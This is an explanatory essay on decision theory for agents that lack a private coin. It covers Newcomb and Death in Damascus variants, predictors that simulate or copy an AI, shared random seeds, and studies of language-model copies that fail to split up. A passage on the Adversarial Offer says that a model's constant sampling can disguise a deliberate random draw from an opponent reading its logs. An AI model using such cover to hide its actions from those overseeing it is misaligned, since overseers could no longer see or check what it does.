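Suppose every participant randomises. Half take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart but can't foresee individual draws, so it forecasts one box for everyone in the first group and two for everyone in the second. It is right about 80% of the people who take one box and 80% of those who take two. To an outside observer, this looks like an ordinary Newcomb problem with an 80% accurate predictor.

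A participant who has decided to take one box with probability 0.8 can infer that the predictor forecast one box and that the opaque box is therefore full. The forecast will be right if the participant takes one box and wrong if they take both. If EDT used the predictor's 80% accuracy, it would value taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. Using what the participant knows, it values them at $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and so recommends taking both, as CDT does.

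Neal suggests a weaker condition, that the forecast has an 80% chance of being right before the participant considers the result of the draw. The example meets it, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. An agent that doesn't know its own odds can't make the deduction. A language model that samples its answer may not know its odds, and the 80% figure could then be its best estimate.

### A predictor that runs several simulations

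Neal thinks that a predictor could forecast a person's choice almost perfectly only by simulating their thoughts in detail. If the simulation is conscious, as Neal assumes, a participant can't tell whether they are real or simulated. A simulated participant who takes one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. If there is only one simulation and the participant wants the real one to get rich, CDT therefore recommends taking one box, as EDT does. Compared with taking both boxes, this costs $1,000 if the participant is real and earns the real participant $1,000,000 if they are simulated, an average gain of $499,500 if the two are equally likely.

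An imperfect simulation might sometimes choose differently from the real person, so the predictor might run three and go with the majority. Neal considers a case in which the choices differ only because every participant, real or simulated, randomises separately and takes one box with probability p. The chance that at least two of the three simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real participant's average payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). This is highest when p is about 0.99983, where it beats always taking one box by eight cents.

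Let e be the small chance of taking both boxes. The real participant gains an average of 1,000e from the transparent box, but loses the million if at least two simulations take both boxes, which has a chance of about 3e². The net gain of 1,000e − 3,000,000e² is highest when e is 1/6,000, where it is about eight cents. With only one simulation, the average loss would be 1,000,000e, so any mixing would lower the average payoff.

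The gain is tiny because the transparent box holds so little. If it held $500,000, the best p under the same formula would be about 0.91, and mixing would earn about $22,000 more than always taking one box.

Participants also have no reason to go against the draw. They have a one in four chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs them $1,000. Otherwise they are simulated, and their choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree. At Neal's best p, the expected cost and benefit are equal, so EDT and CDT both permit either choice.

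All this requires each simulation to make an independent random draw. Neal notes that a predictor could copy an AI running on an ordinary digital computer, run the copy faster in the same artificial environment, and get a perfect prediction. If the copy includes the state of the AI's random number generator, all three simulations will give the same answer, and that answer will match the real choice. The average payoff is then 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), as in Aaronson's version, and the best p is 1.

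## Decision theories that rely on a coin the agent may not have

In Death in Damascus, a traveller who settles on either city should expect Death to be there, and so has a reason to prefer the other. Some causal decision theorists conclude that the traveller should choose at random, but this works only if Death can't foresee the result. Others have tried to do without a coin, but their theories leave the final choice open. In a more recent problem, a seller can profit steadily from buyers who follow causal decision theory and have no private coin.

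### Options that undermine themselves

Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice should be ratifiable. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, puts this in causal terms. Let U_A(B) be the expected utility of option B by CDT, calculated with the beliefs that the agent would have if it were sure of choosing A. Option A is ratifiable if

U_A(A) ≥ U_A(B) for every option B

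When the agent supposes that it will choose A, its beliefs about the world can change, for example about what somebody has predicted. The agent then holds those beliefs fixed and compares the options by their effects.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent that is sure to take both expects the opaque box to be empty, but it still gets $1,000 more by taking both. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a game of matching pennies in which the players can predict each other accurately and neither pure option is ratifiable. A player who wants the coins to match and is sure of showing heads should expect the opponent to have predicted this and to show tails, which makes tails look better. The same reasoning rules out tails, but tossing a fair coin is ratifiable.

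Harper's rule is to consider only the ratifiable options and choose the one with the highest expected utility by CDT. If no option is ratifiable, Harper accepts that CDT recommends nothing.

### Harper's remedy

When a game such as matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, game theorists allow mixed ones. Harper argues that decision theorists should do the same, since Death in Damascus is in effect a zero-sum game between the traveller and Death.

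Suppose that dying is worth −100 and surviving 0. Choosing by a fair coin gives the traveller −50 on average wherever Death is waiting, and no other strategy guarantees as much. Now suppose that staying in Damascus is worth 5 more, because the traveller could visit their mother. EDT recommends staying, which is worth about −95, while a fair coin guarantees an average of −47.5.

Harper also uses a game of Brian Skyrms's, in which ratifiability gives terrible advice to an agent without a coin. A very good predictor has put money under three shells, depending on which one it expects the agent to take:

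| | Predictor expects shell 1 | Predictor expects shell 2 | Predictor expects shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent takes shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Agent takes shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure option. An agent sure to take shell 1 should expect to find nothing under the others, but an agent sure to take shell 2 should expect more money under shell 3, and vice versa. Harper's solution is to take shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3. If the predictor expects each shell with those probabilities and can't foresee the draw, shells 2 and 3 are each worth $73.33, so the agent has no reason to abandon the mix.

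If the predictor can foresee the draw, the same mix earns only $13.33 and is no longer ratifiable, because taking either shell outright looks better. Harper's rule then leaves the agent with ten cents, although an agent that always took shell 3 would get $20. Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* describes a similar problem in which the predictor can foresee even what an undecided agent will eventually choose. The ratifiable option is to undergo torture, which has a payoff of −20, while an agent that chose either of the other options could expect about −1. Schwarz is unsure what the agent should do.

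Harper's assumption that Death can foresee the odds but not the draw also covers draws in the traveller's head, so Harper thinks an ideal reasoner needs no external coin. A traveller who has reasoned their way to even odds, and then has to choose, would have a 50% chance of going to each city. This may be true of some people, but calculating the odds does not by itself make it true of a program. A deliberation routine can finish with 0.5 stored in memory, and another line of code still has to turn that number into an action. If that line picks the first city on a list, the program goes to the same city every time.

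The coin also needs the right odds. Harper still uses a fair coin in the version where the traveller could visit their mother, and a fair coin does give the best guarantee. But suppose the chance of Death being in Damascus always equals x, the traveller's chance of staying. Staying is then worth 5 − 100x and leaving is worth −100(1 − x). These are equal when x is 0.525, so the ratifiable mix is to stay with probability 0.525. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) discusses a version in which the theories of James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius prescribe fleeing with probability 0.474. It notes that an agent can choose this mix only if it has a chance device with those odds. In the models of deliberation that Skyrms and Huttegger developed, the agent can choose only pure acts and remains undecided.

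A game of Reed Richter's shows that it can also matter whether agents' random draws are independent. Two partners each expect the other to make the same choice they do. Each gets 10 if both choose A, 100 if they choose differently, and −1,000 if both choose B. Richter thinks they should choose A. Harper recommends choosing A with probability 0.9244, for an expected utility of 16.8, assuming the partner uses the same probability. But if the two draws always match, the partners never choose differently, and Harper's strategy has an expected utility of about −66.

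### Murder Lesion

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, also defends CDT but warns that mixed acts are "no panacea". The talk discusses Andy Egan's example Murder Lesion, in which an assassin has a gun aimed at King Alfred. Killing the king would bring a golden age, worth 10. Shooting and missing would lead to torture, worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble. They always miss, but 70% of them shoot. People without the lesion never miss, but only 10% of them shoot. The assassin doesn't know whether they have the lesion, and 30% of people in their position do.

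If the chance of having the lesion is x, shooting is worth 10 − 20x. At first x is 0.3, so under CDT shooting is worth 4. But deciding to shoot is evidence of the lesion, since 28% of people shoot (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) and three-quarters of those who do have the lesion.

| What the assassin supposes | Chance of the lesion | Value of shooting | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 4 | 0 |
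| "I will shoot" | 75% | −5 | 0 |
| "I will refrain" | 12.5% | 7.5 | 0 |
| "I will let a coin decide" | 30% | 4 | 0 |

Neither shooting nor refraining is ratifiable, and the last row shows why a coin doesn't help. If the coin is unconnected to the lesion, deciding to use it leaves the chance of the lesion at 30%. Shooting outright is then worth 4 and shooting with probability p is worth 4p, so the assassin would rather shoot than toss the coin, and no mix is ratifiable.

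In Death in Damascus, the coin works because Death has predicted the traveller's mix, so adopting a different mix is evidence that Death may be somewhere else. Nobody has predicted the assassin's mix. Harper's method assumes that the chance of each state, given a mix, is the average of its chances given the pure acts, weighted by the mix's probabilities. If so, shooting with probability 0.6 would be ratifiable. The chance of the lesion would be 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%, which makes shooting and refraining both worth 0. But an act is evidence about the lesion only if the assassin's nerve influenced it, and the coin removes that influence. Harper acknowledges that the assumption can fail, though in a different kind of case.

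Joyce also raises two practical problems. Somebody might penalise the agent for randomising, and the agent might renege when it sees the result. An assassin whose coin comes up "shoot" may still need the nerve to pull the trigger, so the lesion would again affect whether the assassin shoots. A developer can prevent reneging by having ordinary code carry out the result of the draw, but the agent could still be penalised for randomising.

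### Equilibrium in belief

Joyce's alternative doesn't require a coin. On this view, CDT tells an agent to evaluate its options by its current beliefs, but the agent shouldn't act until those beliefs reflect all its relevant evidence, including evidence about what it is likely to do. An assassin who notices that they prefer to shoot should think it more likely that they will, and therefore more likely that they have the lesion. They then re-evaluate their options, and the process settles when they think the chance that they have the lesion is 50%, where shooting and refraining both have an expected value of 0.

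The assassin's confidence that they will shoot then depends on which of their earlier beliefs they keep. If they still think that 75% of people who shoot and 12.5% of people who refrain have the lesion, they end up 60% sure that they will shoot. If they instead keep the belief that 70% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it shoot, they end up 40% sure. Joyce prefers the second calculation because it treats the act as partly an effect of the lesion, but admits having no principled argument against the first.

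Joyce calls the result an equilibrium in belief and compares it with Aumann's reading of mixed strategies as beliefs, although here there is no other player. The 40% measures how strongly the assassin's motives favour shooting, not how often the assassin should shoot. The assassin may rationally shoot or refrain and will regret either choice, but Joyce considers this regret harmless when no option is ratifiable. Egan took the case as a counterexample to CDT because, in his view, CDT recommends shooting when the assassin should refrain. Joyce replies that CDT requires neither act, only that the assassin lean towards refraining.

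This is a reasonable defence of CDT as a theory of rational belief, but it doesn't specify what a developer's program should do. Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and objects to a theory that gives no recommendation when no option is ratifiable. Joyce thinks we should not expect more from decision theory.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) criticises Joyce's account for a different reason. Even after a CDT agent in Death in Damascus has settled its beliefs, it compares the cities by imagining that Death's location is unrelated to its choice. But the agent knows that the two are related, so it is evaluating its options in situations it doesn't expect to occur.

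### The Adversarial Offer

An agent in Death in Damascus has no safe option, so a defender of CDT can blame the situation for the agent's losses. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a problem in which the agent could walk away at no cost. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the agent's choice and put $3 in each box that the agent was predicted not to take. The prediction is right with probability 0.75, and both the agent and the seller know this.

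Whichever box the buyer takes, it has a 0.25 chance of containing money. The buyer would lose $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), so EDT recommends buying nothing.

CDT treats the contents as already settled. Let p1 and p2 be the buyer's probabilities, before deciding, that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2, and let p0 be the probability that the seller predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money with probability p0 + p2, and box 2 with probability p0 + p1. Together these come to

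2p0 + p1 + p2 = 1 + p0

The boxes' probabilities of containing money add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more. Buying that box has an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1, or $0.50, so CDT recommends buying it. Once the buyer has paid, the purchase is evidence about the prediction, and the buyer agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

Even a seller who predicts with 51% accuracy could profit by putting in $2.02 instead of $3. A CDT buyer would still expect to gain at least a cent but would lose about a cent on average.

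Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. Suppose the seller makes the prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday, and it treats that purchase like any other future event, expecting an average loss of $0.25. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

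### Giving the buyer a coin

Oesterheld and Conitzer state at the outset that the buyer has no coin, or none that the seller can't predict. They then ask what happens if the buyer does have one:

| The buyer's coin and the seller's response | What a CDT buyer does | Buyer's average result |
|---|---|---|
| No private coin | Buys a box | −$0.25 |
| Private coin, but the buyer breaks ties alphabetically | Buys a box | −$0.25 |
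| Private coin, and the buyer tosses it to break ties | Buys a box at random | +$0.50 |
| Seller empties the boxes after predicting a toss | May decline | $0 if it declines |
| Seller empties the boxes after seeing a toss | Buys a box without tossing | −$0.25 |

A private coin would turn the buyer's loss into a gain, but ordinary CDT only allows the buyer to toss it and does not require it. Under CDT, tossing the coin is worth the average of the two boxes' values, so it is never better than buying the better box. A buyer that is indifferent between the boxes may toss a coin or take the first box in alphabetical order. The seller can remove the indifference, for example by always adding a cent to box 1.

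Under a version of CDT that requires ratifiable choices, the buyer should use the coin. Without a coin, neither buying nor declining is ratifiable. A buyer who is sure to take one box should expect the money to be in the other, and a buyer who is sure to decline should expect both boxes to be full. The only ratifiable option is to take each box with probability one half. This is Harper's remedy, and it makes a profit against the original seller.

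The seller might also be able to predict the decision to toss, though not the result, and leave both boxes empty for a buyer who will toss. Under Nozick's clause, the predictor in Newcomb's problem likewise leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. In this version of the seller's offer, no option is ratifiable, even with a coin. A buyer who is sure to toss should expect empty boxes and prefer not to buy, but one who is sure not to buy should expect full boxes and prefer to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that ordinary CDT may escape the loss here, because a buyer who thinks the seller probably expected a toss has a reason to decline.

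The seller can prevent this escape by watching for the toss instead of predicting it. If the buyer takes out a coin, the seller removes the money before the buyer opens a box. Tossing now causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT values buying at random at about −$1 and never recommends it. The buyer faces the original problem again and buys a box without tossing. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting a toss is harder than predicting a choice.

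They also sketch a version in which the seller only predicts the toss but raises the prize to offset the buyer's suspicion that the boxes are empty. For example, if the buyer is 80% sure that both boxes are empty, one of them still has at least a 10% chance of being full, so a prize of $11 makes that box look worth buying.

How realistic the last two rows are depends on the agent. An opponent who can read a program's logs might see it call a random-number tool. The call reveals much less if the program draws a random number before every decision, whether it needs one or not. A language model that samples its words draws random numbers all the time, so an opponent who sees it drawing them can't tell from that alone whether it is deliberately tossing a coin or producing ordinary text.

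### How a causal theorist might reply

One defence of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider is that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. But people are fairly predictable, even when being predictable loses them money or points. One online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. The defence would also imply that a deterministic program can't follow CDT if the seller has its source code, because the seller could then predict it completely.

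A defender could instead call the problem irrelevant because it tests the theory under conditions it wasn't designed for. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that we would still need another theory for predictable agents, including AI systems.

A defender of CDT could also respond to the certain loss on Monday by pointing out that CDT often gives different advice at different times. Before a predictor scans an agent's brain for Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to one box. After the scan, it recommends taking both, because the agent can no longer influence the prediction. In the seller's scheme, the prediction is already complete by Monday, and nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain a change in advice.

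CDT could also be changed so that on Tuesday the buyer follows whatever plan it would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the $0.20 fee but not the loss when the seller makes only the Tuesday offer. It is also unclear how far back the planning should start. The modified theory might recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the agent had decided, the day before its brain scan, whether to eat a peppermint, but taking both if it had not faced that earlier decision.

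A more promising change is to let the buyer hold several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the distribution least favourable to it. Under one distribution box 1 is probably empty, and under another box 2 is, so the buyer declines both. The buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This change doesn't require a coin. But if exactly one box is full and the seller can't foresee or detect the toss, choosing a box with a fair coin is worth $0.50 under every distribution, so the buyer would prefer that to declining.

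Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that we should either make a substantial change of this kind to CDT or abandon it. Their case is strong against ordinary CDT run by a predictable program. Their case against a theory that requires randomising depends on whether the seller can detect or predict the use of a coin.

### A simulation that shares the agent's draws

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that thinks it may be a simulation has a reason to take one box, as Neal argues, and the agent needs no coin to do so. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study how far this approach extends. They prove that a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about which copy it might be can endorse the plan that would have been best in advance. The proof requires the predictor's behaviour to vary smoothly with the agent's probabilities of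 choosing each action, and separate random draws for separate actions. They allow mixed strategies partly because agents often have a coin, and partly because the ratifiability version of CDT works badly without one.

A variant of the Adversarial Offer shows why the draws must be separate. In this variant, the seller predicts the buyer's choice by running one simulation of the buyer. If the simulation takes a box, the seller puts $3 in the other one. If it takes neither, the seller puts $3 in one of the two boxes at random. The buyer and the simulation have the same information and follow the same plan.

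If the real buyer and the simulation have separate coins, the best plan is to buy a box at random. The real buyer then picks a different box from the simulation half the time and gains $0.50 on average. If the copies can't randomise independently, for example because they start from the same seed, they always pick the same box. The real buyer then finds it empty and loses $1, so the best plan is to decline.

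But CDT can't recommend declining, even to a buyer that thinks it may be the simulation. Suppose the buyer is sure that both copies will decline. If it is the real buyer, either box has an even chance of holding $3, so buying one is worth $0.50. If it is the simulation, its choice affects only where the money goes, which makes no difference because the real buyer will decline. Buying therefore looks better if the buyer thinks there is any chance it is real. Cooper and colleagues show that changing the buyer's beliefs about what it will do doesn't help, because a real buyer always expects a profit from the box the simulation is less likely to take.

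The result depends on some assumptions about how the buyer reasons about its copy, but it applies to a common engineering practice. Testing an agent in a replay with the same random seed as the real run creates two copies whose random draws are dependent.

### Signs of a hidden coin

Some papers state their assumption about coins less clearly than these do. One sign that a paper assumes a coin is a proof that every decision problem has a stable solution, especially if the proof uses a *fixed-point theorem*. In Death in Damascus, a traveller who expects to choose one city then prefers the other. But if the traveller can stay with any probability from 0 to 1, and the probability they respond with changes continuously with the probability they expect, the two must be equal somewhere in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any number of options. The point where they are equal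 is often a mix of options, which the agent can carry out only if it has a coin or something that works like one.

Skyrms proved a result of this kind for deliberating agents, whose stable solution may be a state of indecision. In the proof, the value of indecision is the average of the options' values, so the proof fails for Schwarz's earlier reason if a predictor can foresee the tie-break. Schwarz adds a case in which Death always foresees the tie-break but correctly predicts straightforward decisions only 60% of the time. An undecided traveller is certain to die, while one who picks a city has a 40% chance of surviving.

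A reader of Schwarz's post replied that Brouwer's theorem still guarantees a solution if indecision counts as a third option that always leads to death. That solution splits the probability evenly between the cities and gives none to indecision. But the reader couldn't see how an even split differs from being undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid the same state. The theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist, but not that the agent has a safe way to act on them.

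The theorem also requires continuity. A seller who leaves the boxes empty if there is any chance the buyer will randomise violates this, because a buyer who declines with probability 0.999 gets a completely different response from one who always declines. Cooper and colleagues describe a milder seller, who in effect runs four simulations with separate draws and fills a box only if all four make the same choice. Against this seller, the best plan is to buy a box about 4.6% of the time. This earns roughly one cent on average, because the simulations usually all decline and the seller then puts $3 in a random box.

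Another sign is a set of options that includes every mixture of its members. Mathematical papers often express this by choosing a policy from Δ(A), the set of all probability distributions over the actions in A. An analyst can check how much this matters by solving the problem again with only the actions in A as options. In Skyrms's shell game, the value of the ratifiable choice then falls from $73.33 to $0.10.

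Finally, a paper may say, as Harper's does, that the predictor knows the agent's policy but not its draw. For a person, this may just mean that the predictor knows them well, but for a program it requires a source of randomness that the predictor can't copy.

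## Identical copies that must act differently

In the last variant of the seller's offer, the buyer would have gained by picking a different box from the one its simulation picked, but it can't do that if the two share a random seed. The same problem arises without a predictor whenever several instances of one program have the same inputs and succeed only if they act differently. They need either private randomness or something that tells them apart.

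### The Platonia dilemma

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, described an extreme case in 1983. A trillionaire gathers 20 people and offers a billion dollars to anyone who sends a telegram by noon the next day, provided nobody else sends one. The 20 people may not confer.

Hofstadter supposed that all 20 players in the Platonia dilemma are ideal reasoners. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) quotes his argument that ideal reasoners in the same situation must reach the same answer if reasoning alone settles it. In a game that looks the same to every player, they can therefore ignore outcomes in which their choices differ and pick the best of the rest. Hofstadter called this *superrationality*. In Fourny's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so superrational players cooperate. But in the Platonia dilemma,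 "everyone sends" and "nobody sends" both win nothing, so the players cannot win without a coin. Twenty instances of a deterministic program are in the same position even if they reason badly, because they all do the same thing.

With private coins, each copy can send a telegram with probability p. The chance that exactly one does so is

20p(1 − p)^19

The chance that exactly one copy sends a telegram is highest at p = 1/20, where it equals 0.95^19, or about 38%. At that p, there is a 36% chance that no copy sends one and a 26% chance that several do. If each copy tossed a fair coin instead, the chance of exactly one telegram would be about 1 in 52,000.

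If the copies share a seed, they all draw the same number, so either all 20 send a telegram or none do. Each copy still sends one with probability 1/20, but the chance of winning is 0.

Labels solve the problem completely. If the copies are numbered 1 to 20 and each knows its number, the program can have only copy 1 send.

| What the 20 copies have | Best policy | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
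| No coins or labels | None works | 0 |
| A shared seed, no labels | None works | 0 |
| Private coins, no labels | Send with probability 1/20 | 38% |
| Labels, no coins | Number 1 sends | 100% |
| Labels and a shared seed | The seed picks who sends | 100% |

In the last row, the seed only makes the selection fair, by giving each copy an equal chance of being the sender.

Labels that narrow down the copies without singling one out are much less useful. If they divide the copies into four groups of five, the first group can be the only one that considers sending, but with p = 1/5 the chance of winning is still just 41%. Even labels that single out a pair give only a 50% chance. Each copy also has to know how its label relates to the others. A copy that knows only its own serial number can't tell whether it has the lowest. It can still feed the serial number and a shared seed into a scrambling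 formula, and send if the result falls in the lowest twentieth of the range. The serial number then works like a private coin, and the chance is again about 38%.

### Choosing one policy for every copy

To choose p, a developer has to compare policies on the assumption that every copy will follow the same one. A copy can't find p by taking the others' behaviour as given. Suppose the copies share a goal and don't care which of them wins, and the other 19 each send with probability 1/20. Sending succeeds if none of the others sends, which has probability 0.95^19. Staying silent succeeds if exactly one of them sends, which has probability 19 × 1/20 × 0.95^18, also equal to 0.95^19. The copy therefore has no reason either to depart from the policy or to prefer it.

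The tie is an instance of a general result. When players share a payoff and have interchangeable positions, the best policy for all of them to follow is a Nash equilibrium. The economist Andrew McLennan published a version of this result in 1998. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger version, which holds even if the policy is only better than similar policies that all the players could follow.

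The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that under the best shared policy, one copy could raise the shared payoff by switching to some action. The developer could then have every copy switch to that action with a tiny probability e. With 20 copies and e = 0.0001, exactly one copy switches about 0.2% of the time, and two or more switch about 0.0002% of the time. A single switch helps on average. Multiple switches may do harm, but they are about a thousand times rarer, and that ratio grows as e shrinks. For a small enough e, the new policy therefore has a higher expected payoff, so the original can't have been the best.

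The absent-minded driver's choices are linked in the same way. Emmons and colleagues note that a game with one forgetful player can be treated as a game among several players who must use the same strategy.

A common policy can be an equilibrium without being the best one. Suppose two identical self-driving taxis must each choose between taking people home and taking people to work. If each group needs one taxi, the payoff is 2 when the taxis split up and 1 when they don't. The best common policy is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If each group is large and needs both taxis, the payoff is 1 when they make the same choice and 0 when they don't. Tossing fair coins is still an equilibrium, since neither taxi can improve matters alone, but it earns only 0.5 on average and is the worst common policy. A developer who checks only that no copy would gain by deviating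 could end up with this policy.

Copies also shouldn't always try to act differently. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. With labels, the robots should try for the larger reward. With only private coins, they could get it at most 39% of the time, so they should all choose a unless the larger reward is above about 2.58.

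If each copy wants the billion dollars for itself and takes the others' choices as given, private coins don't help. Staying silent never wins, so each copy should send, and all 20 telegrams arrive. *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (2025) cites Nash's proof that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, and treats that equilibrium as the baseline when players can't communicate. In this game, every copy sends at that equilibrium, so none of them wins. To do better, the copies have to be bound to the common policy or reason as Hofstadter's players do, treating their choice of the sending probability p as everyone's.

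A randomised common policy can also be fragile. If one taxi starts going to work 51% of the time, the other should always go home. This helps if only one taxi responds, but if both do, they may collide again. Emmons and colleagues found that the best common policy was randomised in 36% to 60% of games with randomly drawn payoffs, depending on the number of players and actions.

### Electing a leader

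The 20 people in Hofstadter's story can't confer, but talking wouldn't help identical deterministic programs. Computer scientists study this problem as *leader election*, in which a network of processors has to choose one of its members to coordinate the rest. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that deterministic processors without identifying labels can't do this in a symmetric network, such as a ring.

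All the processors start in the same state, so in every round they send and receive the same messages and move to the same new state. If one ever announces that it is the leader, all the others announce at the same moment that they are the leader too. More time, more memory or a better program does not change this.

Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh showed soon afterwards that coins remove the obstacle for processors in a ring of known size. The simplest case has two copies. Each tosses a fair coin and tells the other the result. If the results differ, the copy with heads leads, and if they match, both toss again. The results differ half the time, so the expected number of rounds E satisfies

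E = 1 + E/2

which gives E = 2. The chance that the copies are still tied after ten rounds is less than one in a thousand, and it shrinks towards zero as they continue, so they succeed with probability 1. No number of rounds is certain to be enough, however.

A biased coin also breaks the tie between copies, but more slowly than a fair one. Two instances of a language model that each output "heads" 73% of the time differ in 39% of rounds, so they need about 2.5 rounds on average. If they output "heads" 97% of the time, they need about 17. Each copy must make a new draw every round, independent of the other's, or a tie can last forever.

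Larger groups can choose a leader in one round if each copy draws a long random number and announces it, and the copy with the highest number leads. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, built this into a neural network that several agents share. Each agent draws a number at every step, and the network ignores information about agents with lower numbers when it chooses that agent's action. In a game where two agents must choose opposite actions, agents using this network succeeded every time, while those using the other shared networks succeeded about half the time. Patil and colleagues describe the agents as sharing random bits, but each agent draws its own bits before announcing them, so the agents do not have a shared seed.

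The agents also need a common rule for using their random numbers. When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with unstructured noise inside the network, the agents won no games in a simplified version of StarCraft.

### Labels and coins for language models

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, compared labels with sampling randomness directly. Two instances of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, had ten steps to collect eight objects. At each step, both chose an object at the same time without communicating. If they chose different objects, they collected both, and if they chose the same one, they got nothing. The prompt told each instance to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that its label implied. The table shows how many of the 150 attempts with each set-up succeeded:

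| Temperature | No labels | "A0" and "A1" | "Leader" and "Follower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 92.7% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 12.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.0 | 11.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

In another version, the instances collected an object only if both chose it. They succeeded every time in all nine set-ups, so they needed labels only when they had to choose differently.

At temperature 0, the unlabelled instances still chose different objects on about a fifth of their steps, most likely because of the server noise described earlier. That noise provided far too little randomness for them to finish the task.

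Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness can make up for a poorly worded label but can't replace the label. This is true of the randomness these instances got from sampling, but not of randomness in general. They prove that two agents who draw separately from the same distribution over eight objects have at least a one in eight chance of colliding, and at most a 27% chance of finishing in the minimum of four steps. But the instances had ten steps, and two agents that each picked uniformly among the remaining objects would finish in that time about 98% of the time. The unlabelled instances finished in only 11% of runs at a temperature of 1 because their choices were concentrated on the same few objects.

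Labels also fail if the agents don't use them. With a plain prompt at temperature 0, no pair finished the task, even when one instance was labeled the leader and the other the follower. Both instances saw the same scene and chose the same obvious object, and after each collision they changed their choices in the same way. The word "leader" doesn't specify which objects belong to the leader, so a developer should state this or give a rule for deciding it.

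Any difference in the inputs can act as an accidental label that distinguishes the copies. At a temperature of 0.7, pairs with a plain prompt chose different objects 41% of the time when both saw the list in the same order, and 95% of the time when one saw it reversed, because each tended to choose from the top of its own list. When both had to choose the same object, reversing one list cut their success rate from 97% to zero.

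### Copies that know they are copies

A capable model might be expected to realise that its partner will think of the same thing, and so toss a coin. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested 16 language models and 301 people in late 2025. They asked each participant to name something, such as a city or a colour, and varied what counted as success. The figures show how often two people, or two copies of one model, gave the same answer:

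| Goal | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Name anything valid | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% |

The models understood the task. When they had to differ, their written reasoning was mostly about choosing something obscure, but copies often chose the same obscure answer. Agreement ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B, which gave fewer than two different answers per question on average in 50 attempts. Telling the models that they were paired with an identical copy reduced agreement by only two percentage points, while pairing different models reduced it to 8%.

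In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 13 models played one-shot games against copies of themselves and were told so in the prompts. Each copy stated a probability for every action, and the experimenters calculated the average result, so each copy could randomize independently, with any odds, just by stating them. A score of 1 is the best possible joint result, 0 matches the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 is the worst possible joint result.

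Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded copies for choosing differently. In the simplest such game, with two actions and equal prizes, copies that each flip a fair coin score 0, and a score of −0.5 means the copies choose the same action three times in four. These models put most of the probability on one action, although they could have scored 0 by stating equal odds.

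GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer hosted model, scored at least 0.86 in these games. Sinishaw and colleagues say that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but independent randomness alone can't explain such a score. In the simplest game, two copies that have identical inputs and randomize independently can choose differently at most half the time, which scores 0. The experimenters ran the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so the prompts or payoff tables most likely differed in some way that the model could use as a label.

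The models did worse in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the 11 open-weight models in congestion games, where four to six agents lose out if too many use the same resource. With two actions, eight of the models scored below 0. The two best, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B, scored about 0.5 with two actions but slightly below 0 with three.

### How the failure appears

When copies fail to split up, too many choose the same option. Each copy's choice can look sensible in its own log, so the problem may be visible only when the copies' choices are added up.

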